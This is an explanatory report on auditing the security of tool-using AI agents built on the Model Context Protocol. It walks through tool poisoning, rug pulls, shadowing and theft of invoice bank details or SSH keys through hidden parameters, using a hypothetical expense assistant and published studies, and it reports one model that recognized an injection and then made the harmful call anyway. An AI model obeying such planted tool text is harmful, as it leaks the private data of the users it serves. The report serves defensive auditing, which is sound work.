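# Reporting Security Findings for Tool-Using AI Agents: Supply-Chain Checks and Runtime Enforcement

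## What does a security audit of a tool-using AI agent examine?

A security audit of an AI agent tests whether someone other than the user can use the agent's tools, data and permissions to harm the user. The auditor then reports each flaw so that other people can check and fix it. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets the model choose and call tools over several steps. A tool is a function that the program can run for the model, such as querying a database, making a web request or sending an email. Each tool has a description, which includes its name, some explanatory text and a schema of its parameters. The model works out from this description what the tool does and when to call it. Many agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, for a particular kind of task.

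The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent's host program discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) described it as the de facto standard for connecting AI services and warned that its spread had outpaced its security model. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026).

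### An example: the expense assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company's accounts department uses an AI agent. A clerk types requests such as "convert the March invoices to euros and email the total to the finance manager". The host program runs on the clerk's computer and connects the model to three MCP servers.

| Server | Who runs it | Tools | Credential | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
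| Invoices | The company | `list_invoices`, `read_invoice` | Read-only token | All supplier invoices, with names, addresses, amounts and bank account numbers |
| Currency | An outside vendor, over the internet | `convert_currency` (amount, from, to, date) | Key for the vendor's rate service | Exchange rates only |
| Mail | The company | `send_email` (recipient, subject, body) | Token to send from the clerk's mailbox | Sending to any address inside or outside the company, but not reading mail |

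The clerk approved all three servers once, at set-up, and chose "always allow", so the host runs every later call without asking. The clerk often writes to suppliers about their invoices, so mail to outsiders is part of the job. The host logs the name, arguments, result and time of each call, but not the tool descriptions, and it kept no copy of the ones the clerk approved. The currency server appears to be the least powerful of the three.

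### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the clerk asks for a Danish supplier's invoice in euros. The host has already created one client, a small connector, for each server. The currency client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification covering this exchange, each entry has a name, a description and an input schema. It may also have a display title, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour.

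The host then copies the entries into the model's context, the text that the model works from at each step. Beretta, Carlock and Pease likewise describe a tool call in which the user's prompt goes to the model together with the names, descriptions and parameters of the tools. Once the model has the invoice, it replies with text that proposes a call to `convert_currency` with an amount, two currency codes and a date. The model cannot run anything itself, so the host turns the proposal into a `tools/call` request, attaches the credential and sends it. When the result comes back, the host adds it to the context, and the model either answers the clerk or proposes another call.

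| Step | Who wrote the text | Who holds the credential | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host asks for the tool list | The host's developer | The host | Nothing |
| Server returns its descriptions | The currency vendor | The host | Nothing after set-up |
| Host builds the context | The host's developer, the clerk and the operators of all three servers | The host; the model has none | The clerk's own request |
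| Model proposes a call | The model | The host | Nothing, because of "always allow" |
| Host executes the call | The model (arguments) and the host (the rest) | The host | Nothing |
| Result enters the context | The currency vendor | The host | The final answer |

The clerk wrote one sentence of the text that shapes the model's proposal, and the vendor wrote much more. Keeping credentials away from the model also protects less than it seems to, because the host attaches the right credential to whatever call the model proposes.

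Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation limits what the vendor can read, but the vendor's text can still influence the model because descriptions from all three servers share one context. The currency description is present when the model decides whether to send an email, even if nobody has asked for a conversion. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) showed that a hostile server can affect an agent in this way before anyone calls its tools. Tool poisoning means putting instructions in a tool's description or other metadata to make the model act against the user.

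### The confused deputy

Older software interfaces keep commands and data apart. A program can send a database its query separately from a customer's input, and the database will not execute the input. Wallarm's *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary* contrasts this with MCP, where tool descriptions, tool results and the user's instructions all reach the model in the same context with no structural separation. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize the user's words over a tool's. This training makes a model ignore many planted instructions, but not all of them reliably, so an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a version gets through.

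Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it holds authority from one party and another party tricks it into using that authority. The clerk has authorized the expense assistant to read invoices and send mail, but the currency vendor is not authorized to do either. If the vendor's text leads the model to read an invoice and mail its contents to a stranger, the invoice and mail servers both receive valid tokens and correctly allow the requests. Because no access check fails, an auditor who tests each server alone can miss the problem.

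The potential harm depends on how much authority the user granted. The NSA describes a case involving the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which users gave blanket access to their repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

Writers on MCP also use "confused deputy" in narrower senses, and each requires a different fix. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* applies it to a high-privilege server that isn't given the identity of the user behind a request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies it to proxy servers in front of third-party services, where a malicious client can obtain authorization codes without the user's consent. A company could fix both problems and still have an agent that follows the currency vendor's instructions.

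### What the protocol guarantees after July 2026

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027. In its rules, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason.

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, *Key Changes* (2026), the revision's largest change was to remove sessions and the opening handshake, so every request now stands alone. A server's tool list may change over time and depend on the caller's authorization, but it must not vary between connections. An auditor with the clerk's authorization should therefore receive the same list as the clerk's host at that moment. The revision also tightened authorization by requiring the client to check a login service's identity before going further, when the response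 includes it. The client must never reuse credentials from one such service with another.

Tool lists now also have a lifetime, after which a client should treat its copy as stale. The specification's example uses five minutes, so a tool's description can change between two requests made on the same morning.

Much depends on whom a rule binds. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. Those duties protect the clerk from a careless vendor, but a hostile one will ignore them, and may send the auditor a clean list and the clerk a poisoned one. Rules for the host are worth more, because the company can inspect its own host. Most of these are only recommendations:

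- keep a human in the loop who can refuse a call
- ask for confirmation of sensitive operations
- show the user a tool's inputs before sending them
- validate results before the model receives them
- log tool use

Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The tools page has no matching requirement for the description field, though the model uses it to choose tools. The previous revision's overview advised caution about descriptions of tool behaviour in general, but stated that Model Context Protocol "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". In May 2026 the NSA observed that a server could often change its capabilities or data access after users had approved it, without a new approval. The July changelog lists nothing that would alter this.

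With sessions removed, a server that needs to remember something between calls now returns a handle, a string that the model keeps in its context and passes back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can therefore obtain a working credential. That is right for servers without authentication, where the handle alone grants access. For other servers, the specification's guidance for tool designers recommends, but does not require, checking the caller's authorization against the handle on every call. This would make a stolen handle useless to a stranger, so the auditor has to test whether a given server does it. The check does not stop the clerk's own agent from using the handle on somebody else's instructions.

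### What the auditor collects

*Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), a white paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers the protocol and its transport, threat modelling, the supply chain of servers and tools, identity and access, and deployment. An auditor can turn these topics into a list of things to obtain and read for a single agent.

- The model and its prompts: the exact model version, the host's standing instructions and any skills. A planted instruction that one version ignores may work on the next.
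- Tool code: as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* stresses, an MCP server is a web API with the flaws of any other. A server may leave a tool off a user's list and still run it when that user calls it by name.
- Tool descriptions: the full text that reaches the model, schemas included. The auditor captures it from the running host, since the vendor's documentation may differ.
- Configuration: the connected servers, the calls that need approval, and the host's treatment of two tools with the same name. The NSA reports that attackers have used such collisions to get their own code loaded.
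- Dependencies: the packages that the host and servers rely on, and the tools developers test them with. One flaw in MCP Inspector, a testing tool, let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1. It has the public identifier CVE-2025-49596.
- Credentials: what each one opens, how long it lasts and who can use it. A server's age is a clue here. MCP launched without any authorization framework and gained one in March 2025, as Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, recounts, so early servers may rest on assumptions that the standard has since dropped.
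- The host program: how it assembles the context, when it attaches credentials, and which calls it is able to refuse.
- Logs: the NSA recommends recording exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of results. The expense assistant's log would show that an email went to a stranger. It would not show the description that prompted it.

### From weakness to finding

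Auditors distinguish between a weakness, an attack, an impact and a finding. A weakness is an error in design, code or configuration. In the expense assistant, the host lets an outside vendor's text steer a model that can send mail, and nothing outside the model checks where the mail goes. An attack exploits the weakness. Here, the vendor or an intruder on its systems edits the `convert_currency` description to include an instruction to mail invoice details to an outside address. The impact is the resulting harm, in this case the disclosure of suppliers' bank account numbers. A finding is the auditor's documented claim, supported by evidence, that links the weakness to a possible attack and its impact. The distinction is useful in practice because one weakness may allow several attacks, and CWE, the public catalogue of weakness types, describes only the weaknesses.

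Findings also differ in how much the auditor has shown. A suspicious sentence in a description is a candidate finding, because the model might ignore it. It becomes a validated finding when a recorded run shows the security violation happening in the working agent with its normal defences on.

### Two layers of control

Provenance checks establish who published a component, whether anyone reviewed it and whether it has changed since. Most of these checks happen at admission, the decision to let a tool, server or skill into a registry or deployment, and methods such as signing and pinning are used to detect later changes. The company could identify the currency vendor, read its description, keep a copy and compare that copy with each new list. Schneider points out that the operator of a remote server can change a description at will, or on a timer, whereas a local server changes through a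 package update that the user has to install. The user could check for changes before installing the update, though Schneider thinks few people do.

Runtime enforcement is a control outside the model that allows, changes or blocks an action while the agent is running. For the expense assistant, it could be a rule that no email containing a bank account number may leave the company. The rule applies whatever the vendor's text has led the model to propose. Some controls also use data-flow tracking, which records the source of each value during a run so that rules can restrict where it goes. A single product may combine runtime enforcement with provenance checks. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a design whose runtime enforcement includes lists of allowed and denied tools, call rate limits and refusal by default when a component fails. The gateway also compares each tool's schema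 with a stored baseline, which is a provenance check even though it happens while the agent is running.

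## How does a poisoned tool description take effect?

The host puts the currency vendor's description into the model's context before the model acts on the clerk's request. Suppose an intruder takes over the vendor's server some weeks after set-up and edits the entry for `convert_currency`. The intruder adds an optional text parameter with an ordinary name, such as `reference`, and writes in the description that a conversion needs the supplier's payment details. The rest of the entry stays as the clerk approved it.

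### One poisoned request, step by step

The clerk now asks for the Danish supplier's invoice in euros, as before.

| Step | What happens | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server returns the edited description and schema | The clerk approved this server at set-up, and the host kept no copy to compare |
| 2 | The host adds the new text to the context | The host does this with every description |
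| 3 | The model calls `read_invoice` | The clerk asked about this invoice, and the token covers it |
| 4 | The model calls `convert_currency` and puts the supplier's name and bank account number in the new parameter | The clerk chose "always allow", and the vendor's server is the right destination for a conversion |
| 5 | The server returns a correct amount in euros and keeps the bank details | The vendor's server lies outside the company's control |

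As with any confused deputy, every access check passes, and none of them tests whether a bank account number belongs in a currency conversion. The intruder never needs the invoice token, and the clerk gets the right answer and has no reason to look further. The host's log records the call's arguments, so anyone who opened that entry would find the account number.

The model follows the planted sentence for much the same reason it follows honest ones: tool descriptions are there to guide it. Honest descriptions contain plenty of instructions, such as which date format to use or which tool to call first. Of the 125 harmless descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) collected from ten public servers in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, several direct the model to a different tool. A model that ignored all such guidance would use its tools badly. But a request for payment details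 has the same grammatical form as a request for a date, and the model can't reliably tell from the text whom the request serves. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *MCPTox* that an effective poisoned description also specifies when to act and offers a plausible reason, such as a security check.

The attack depends on what the agent can access as well as on the model following the planted instructions. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described the mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out as a toxic combination. The expense assistant has all three: the invoice server holds the private data, the currency vendor can supply the instructions, and both the currency tool and the mail tool can carry data out of the company.

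### Harm without a call to the poisoned tool

The intruder could also leave the currency tool's parameters alone and plant an instruction to mail invoice details to an outside address. The model might then follow that instruction the next time the clerk writes to a supplier, without calling `convert_currency` at all.

*MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated both routes on Cursor, a popular coding agent. In the first experiment, the company connected Cursor to a tool for adding two numbers that had a spare text parameter and hidden instructions. Cursor read the user's private SSH key and a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other servers, then sent both through the spare parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even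 the extended view hid the key.

For the second experiment, Invariant Labs added a trusted server that could send email and put a false rule about how email worked on this system in the number tool's description. Cursor then addressed every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the email call, not in the agent's visible replies. These demonstrations used one product, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

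Later that month Trail of Bits described the same weakness as "line jumping", because the hostile text reaches the model before the security checks. Its example described an invented operating system on which every command supposedly needed a certain prefix. The prefix actually gave every account on the machine access to the user's home directory. The applications the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools.

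Human approval offers limited protection. Trail of Bits pointed out that people often ask an assistant for help at the edge of their own expertise, so they may not notice a harmful addition to an unfamiliar command. The clerk is better placed than a novice programmer because a strange recipient is easy to spot if the host displays it, but the host won't display it if the clerk has chosen "always allow". Avoiding a suspect tool does not help, because its description stays in the context until somebody disconnects the server or removes the entry.

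### Variants by what changes and when

Writers use "tool poisoning" for several attacks that differ in what the attacker controls and when the hostile text arrives. These differences affect which review could have caught an attack.

| Variant | What the attacker controls | When it arrives | In the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile from the start | A description, schema or other metadata | Before approval | The vendor ships `convert_currency` with the planted sentence already in it |
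| Rug pull | The same fields, or the tool's behaviour | After approval | The intruder edits the entry some weeks after set-up |
| Shadowing | One tool's name or description, aimed at another tool | Before or after approval | The currency description contains a rule about `send_email` |
| Tuning for selection | Wording that promotes the tool over others | Before or after approval | The vendor describes its converter as the right choice for every question about money |
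| Hostile output | The result of a call | During a run, after the call | The server returns an exchange rate followed by an instruction |

A reviewer can catch text that is hostile from the start by reading everything the model will read, including parameter descriptions, where attackers can also place instructions. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) also warns about zero-width characters and lookalike letters, which a human reader would miss. On the evidence so far, ordinary language deserves more attention than unusual characters. Shaikh and Montaruli found that payloads in unusual Unicode characters failed in all 209 scored trials, while ordinary description attacks succeeded in 27.2%.

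A rug pull changes a tool after it has been reviewed, so the earlier review can no longer be relied on. Pinning can reveal an edited description, but *MCPThreatHive* also counts changes to a server's behaviour as rug pulls, and those may leave the description unchanged.

*MCPGuard* (2025) covers both senses of "shadowing". In the first, a hostile server registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate one, so that the host runs the wrong tool. In the second, the hostile tool's description contains a supposed global rule that changes how the model uses other tools, as in the false email rule in Cursor. A host that refuses duplicate names stops only the first. Invariant Labs pointed out that an attacker can combine shadowing with a rug pull, after which the user would see only trusted tools in the session.

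Tuned metadata may contain no instruction about private data. The attacker wants the model to choose a particular tool, which then receives whatever data the task involves. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small test on a router, a model that decides which tools to show the agent. One attacker's tool reached the agent in 39 of 39 tasks when its description said it must be selected for every task. Two softer phrasings never worked. The test used only one poisoned tool, so it mainly shows how much a small change in wording can matter.

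Malicious instructions work differently in tool results than in tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against a small Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. The researchers suggest that a result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a description sits among many others and has to specify when it applies. An agent that resists one kind of attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

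OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, defines tool poisoning broadly. In its *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, the term means that an adversary compromises tools, plugins "or their outputs" to feed the model malicious, misleading or biased context. This definition includes hostile output, whereas Invariant Labs and Wang and colleagues restrict the term to metadata. It is also broad enough to include rug pulls, shadowing and tuned metadata. A separate entry, "Shadow MCP Servers", is about servers that staff run without approval, not shadowing.

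### Microsoft's account of a finance agent

Microsoft's incident response team described an attack much like the one on the expense assistant, in guidance that TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* dates to 30 June 2026. In Microsoft's account, a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can access the company's approved supplier records, its email, and a third-party server that checks banking details. The service owner approves that server for production without a separate security review.

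A developer then pushes an update to the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now contains hidden instructions for the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarize them and add that invoice summary to the call as an extra parameter, supposedly for fraud detection. In some configurations a changed description does not trigger a new approval, so the instructions take effect immediately.

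An analyst later asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the banking check. The server replies that the details are valid and passes the summary to an endpoint that the attacker controls. The query runs with the analyst's permissions, and the call goes to a server on the company's allowlist. Microsoft warns that the default settings may not trigger an alert.

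The attack combines a rug pull with data theft through a parameter, and it takes data on far more than the one supplier the analyst asked about. Microsoft presents it as an attack pattern, without naming a victim or giving a success rate, but reports that such techniques were observed in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. Its main advice is to review changes to a tool description the same way as changes to the agent's standing instructions.

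### How often the attack works

Wang and colleagues built the first large test of tool poisoning. They took 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and had language models help write 1,348 malicious test cases, which people then checked. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers placed that tool's description in the tested model's instructions, next to the server's genuine tools, and recorded the call the model proposed.

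The cases follow these templates:

- The user asks for something the poisoned tool appears to offer, and its description tells the model to do something harmful with another tool first. This succeeded in 36.7% of cases on average.
- The user asks for something else, and the description contains a rule that calls for an extra harmful action. This succeeded in 26.7%.
- The user asks for something else, and the description contains a rule that changes a parameter of the legitimate call, such as an email's recipient. This succeeded in 46.7%.

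Wang and colleagues think the last template works best because the model still calls the tool the user wanted and only one value is wrong.

The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The study's 20 agents are 16 models, four of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. The printed case counts for the templates add up to 1,497 instead of 1,348, and the unweighted average of the 20 printed rates is 37.0% instead of 36.5%. Neither discrepancy would change the conclusion that the attack worked on many models of that period.

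Models rarely recognized the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count this as success because they wanted a legitimate tool to do the damage. Under that rule, the theft through `convert_currency` would probably count as a failed attack.

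All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026, with 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and one called the model directly for comparison. Each agent had access to a planted secret, a hostile server and a harmless server with five working tools. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the agents run their tool calls, and they used a web server to record any data that arrived at the attacker's address.

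Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the scored combinations, or 2,113 of 9,215. The evidence behind these successes varies in strength:

| Strongest evidence | Combinations | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The secret itself reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% |

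Proven theft of the secret thus occurred in just under 3% of scored combinations. That is probably too low an estimate of the danger. In 1,067 of the cases with the weakest evidence, the agent called a tool on the hostile server that recorded the call but sent nothing onward. A real attacker running that server would already have had whatever the call contained.

Attack success rates varied widely between models. The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, and turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every Qwen3 model they tested. The newer results don't support this as a general rule. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older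 ones, whereas Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences to the effort each company puts into training its models to resist attacks. They also caution that the scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training.

Recognizing an attack did not always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten combinations, but in four of them it identified the planted text as an injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

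### Frameworks pass the text through

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Every framework passed the text to the model without checking it. Eight of the frameworks and the direct connection had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios. AG2's rate was 4.6%, but only because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. The model still produced the malicious request, and a different way of running tools might have carried it out.

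Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server provides. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the host should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, which the expense assistant's host does not do. The pair also quote Microsoft's security response centre, which rejected a report on its AutoGen framework because the documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. But Microsoft's incident responders want companies to treat each such server as a supply-chain risk. Both positions can be correct, since one concerns a flaw in a product and the other its safe use, but together they leave the checking to whoever deploys the agent.

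### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent program fixed and changed only the model. Across nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attacks that entered through servers and tools succeeded 62.5% of the time on average. That is much higher than either 36.5% in 2025 or 22.9% in 2026, so those two figures don't show that the attack became a third less effective.

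| Test | Models | Where the attack enters | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16, in 20 settings | Descriptions | The model proposes a harmful call to a legitimate tool | 36.5% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 | Mostly descriptions, with some results and other fields | The agent issues a call that serves the attack, or a request reaches the attacker | 22.9% |
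| Birhan and colleagues | 9 | Schemas, results and server behaviour | A separate criterion for each attack, checked by a program or a judging model | 62.5% |

The rate depends heavily on the test's design, as models that appear in two of the tests show. GPT-5.5, for example, has a rate of 12.4% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test and 61.8% on the server and tool attacks of Birhan and colleagues. The second set includes attacks in which the model merely accepts manipulated content, and others that are only partly visible to it.

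DeepSeek-R1's results differ even more, with 70.9% in the test by Wang and colleagues and 3.6% in the later one. The definition of success is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because Shaikh and Montaruli also counted calls that never delivered any data as successes. The attack texts and the available tools differed as well. DeepSeek-R1 might also have looked resistant because it often failed to use tools at all. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check for this by measuring how often each model completed its task without an attack.

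An average also depends on which models and attacks the researchers included. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a related scheme through which web pages offer tools to agents. GPT-5.4's rate in that study ranged from 0% to 78% across five attacks that relied on how a tool was described. None of these studies covers the newest models available in December 2026, so their rates for particular models may already be out of date.

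Task length also matters. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a 20-round task and a plainly worded poisoned description that was supposed to take effect when a certain text appeared. The larger models sometimes obeyed it in early rounds, but its success rate soon fell to nearly zero, apparently because the models lost track of the condition as the context grew. *SEAL* also found that an attacker can overcome this decline, so a long task alone doesn't protect an agent. The clerk's requests usually take two or three calls, so the expense assistant's tasks are closer to the early rounds, where even the plainly worded description sometimes worked.

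## How do auditors find weaknesses and show that they are real?

Published attack rates depend so heavily on the model, the tools and the test that the company can't use them to judge whether its own expense assistant is vulnerable. An auditor has to examine the agent itself. Reading the code, configuration and tool descriptions lets the auditor check much of the agent quickly, but it yields only candidate findings. To validate one, the auditor has to run the agent and record the harm.

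### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, March 2026) describes a tool of the same name that does this for agents written in Python. It looks for untrusted data that reaches dangerous operations, exposed credentials, risky MCP settings and excessive system privileges. The tool labels its alerts with OWASP's risk categories and can export them in SARIF, a standard format for scan results.

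The tool follows untrusted data by a method called taint analysis:

1. It marks values that an outsider might control, such as a function's parameters, the model's replies and incoming web requests.
2. It builds a graph of how those values move through the function.
3. It looks for code that cleans or checks the values on the way.
4. It searches the graph for a route from a marked value to a dangerous operation, such as a shell command or a database query.

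Suppose the company's `list_invoices` tool inserted a supplier's name from the model's call directly into a database query. Agent Audit would mark the name as untrusted, trace it into the query and report a possible SQL injection, a flaw that lets text meant as data change the query.

Each alert has a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 if the alert is in a function that the model can call and at 0.55 if it is in an ordinary function. More than twenty adjustments can then change the score.

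| Score | Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | Block | Fix immediately |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | Warn | Probably a real problem |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Info | For information |
| Below 0.30 | Suppressed | Probably a false alarm |

If Agent Audit finds a check on the value, it multiplies the alert's score by 0.20. An alert at 0.90 then drops to 0.18, and the tool suppresses it. This reduction makes sense when the check makes the value safe, but Agent Audit also applies it for `isinstance()`, a Python function that tests only a value's type. A hostile supplier name is text, so it would pass a test for text and could still change the query.

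Agent Audit reads nine MCP configuration formats as structured data and flags settings such as overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources and missing authentication. A separate command connects to a running server and requests its tool list without calling any tools. It searches the tool descriptions for planted instructions, suspicious web addresses and attempts to steer other tools, and compares tool names across servers to catch near-duplicates. Zhang, Nian and Zhao describe this command for stdio, the connection that MCP uses for servers on the same computer. The currency server is on the internet, so the auditor may have to capture its description from the host and check it another way.

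Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a set of 22 samples and raised 6 false alarms. Two general scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws with no false alarms. But the same team built the tool and the benchmark, so the tool's rules may work better on these samples than on an unfamiliar agent. The published results for Bandit also contain an error or an unexplained omission, because 11 flaws found and 26 missed add up to 37, not 42. Bandit's reported recall, the share of known flaws it found, is 29.7%, which matches 11 of 37. Out of 42 it would be 26.2%. Both figures are far below Agent Audit's recall.

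Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function, so it could miss the connection if one function received the supplier's name and another put it in the query. It checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns. But it scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, which is fast enough for developers to run it on every change.

Descriptions and skills are harder to scan than code because a harmful instruction can be an ordinary sentence. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner found 91% of malicious skills but flagged 55% of harmless ones. If 10 skills in a catalogue of 1,000 were malicious, a scanner with those rates would catch about nine and raise about 545 false alarms. Records from running the skills greatly helped a language model judge them. When the model saw only the skills' content, it wrongly flagged 21 harmless skills. Adding static evidence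 cut the false alarms to three, but the model then found only 35% of the malicious skills. With execution records instead, it found 79% and raised five false alarms.

A clean scan is also weak evidence of safety. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested this on general Python code, not agents. Of their 1,355 samples, 654 passed both Bandit and Semgrep. A language model then suggested 394 possible flaws in those samples, and automated exploit tests fully or partly confirmed flaws in 95 of them, or 14.53%. The samples came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately risky code, so the share in ordinary software may well be lower. For agents, the outcome also depends on the model. *AgentTrap* (2026) concludes that static analysis cannot establish how a particular model, framework and environment will handle a malicious skill.

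### Validation by execution

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, used static analysis to decide what to test and then ran the agent to see whether the suspected flaw caused harm. Their tool works as follows:

1. AgentLens turns the agent's code into a graph. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the interface to the model, and the links show which components call each other or pass data.
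2. It attaches suspected weaknesses to the nodes, using public vulnerability databases and its own scan of the code.
3. It adds the agent's guardrails, such as input checks, permission rules and requests for human approval.
4. It searches for paths from the places where outside text enters to operations that could do damage, and removes duplicates.
5. For each path, a language model writes a test and builds a realistic task of up to five turns around it.
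6. AgentLens runs the task with the agent's original defences on and checks the result for a security violation.

The researchers defined what would count as a violation for each type of flaw before they began, and security experts reviewed the findings. They tested over several turns because some operations become available only after earlier steps in a task. When they removed either the multiple turns or the information about guardrails, AgentLens confirmed fewer flaws in Aider, one of the agents tested.

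In the expense assistant, one path would run from the currency description through the model to `read_invoice`, and then to `convert_currency`, which sends data outside the company. The weakness is that nothing checks the arguments before they leave. The host's approval prompt is the only guardrail on this path, and the clerk switched it off by choosing "always allow". The auditor should test with "always allow" on, because turning the prompt back on would test a safer agent than the one the clerk uses.

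Lv and colleagues tested five popular open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Components with suspected weaknesses | Paths tested | Validated vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The 44 validated vulnerabilities make up 62.86% of the paths, and 12 of them have CVE identifiers so far. Goose had almost ten times as many suspect components as Roo-Code but only two more validated vulnerabilities, so the number of suspected weaknesses does not reliably predict how many an attacker could use. One of the 12, CVE-2026-81835, concerns Roo-Code's failure to separate a hostile MCP server's responses from trusted instructions.

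A validated vulnerability may not matter in every deployment. Lv and colleagues include harmful actions that begin with the user's own request, since one user of a shared system may attack another. For example, CVE-2026-19059 lets a user of MetaGPT read files outside the agent's workspace. But if the agent runs on the clerk's own computer, the clerk may already be allowed to read those files. Before applying such a finding to the expense assistant, the auditor has to work out who the attacker would be and what they would gain.

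Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and with AgentFuzz, which generates and varies prompts to trigger flaws. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 validated vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. On Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, so it can miss those that need several steps.

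Agent Audit scored zero on Langflow because none of the alerts it raised held up when the researchers checked them. For instance, it reported dummy keys in test files as real credentials, even though it is designed to lower the confidence score for such files. Lv and colleagues were comparing their own tool with two others on only two programs, so the exact ratios should be treated with caution. Still, the result shows that a tool can score well on a benchmark of known flaws and yet produce no validated findings in a working agent.

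Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five agents. To estimate what AgentLens misses, the researchers ran it on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Without AgentLens, the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found none of these flaws in one attempt and two in each of two others. The model may have seen some of the public reports in training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that memory alone doesn't explain the 15 finds.

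AgentLens's results also vary between runs. It validated seven vulnerabilities in four of five repeat runs on Aider and eight in the other. All five runs used the same graph, so repeating the whole process might produce more variation.

Automated validation can produce false findings too. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an agent that writes a faulty test program, sees it crash and attributes the crash to the software under test. The benchmark checks only for a crash, so the agent gets credit for a flaw in its own code. The auditor of the expense assistant can guard against a similar mistake by repeating the test with the original currency description. If bank details still leave the company, the planted sentence isn't the cause.

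### Auditing the agent's own runtime

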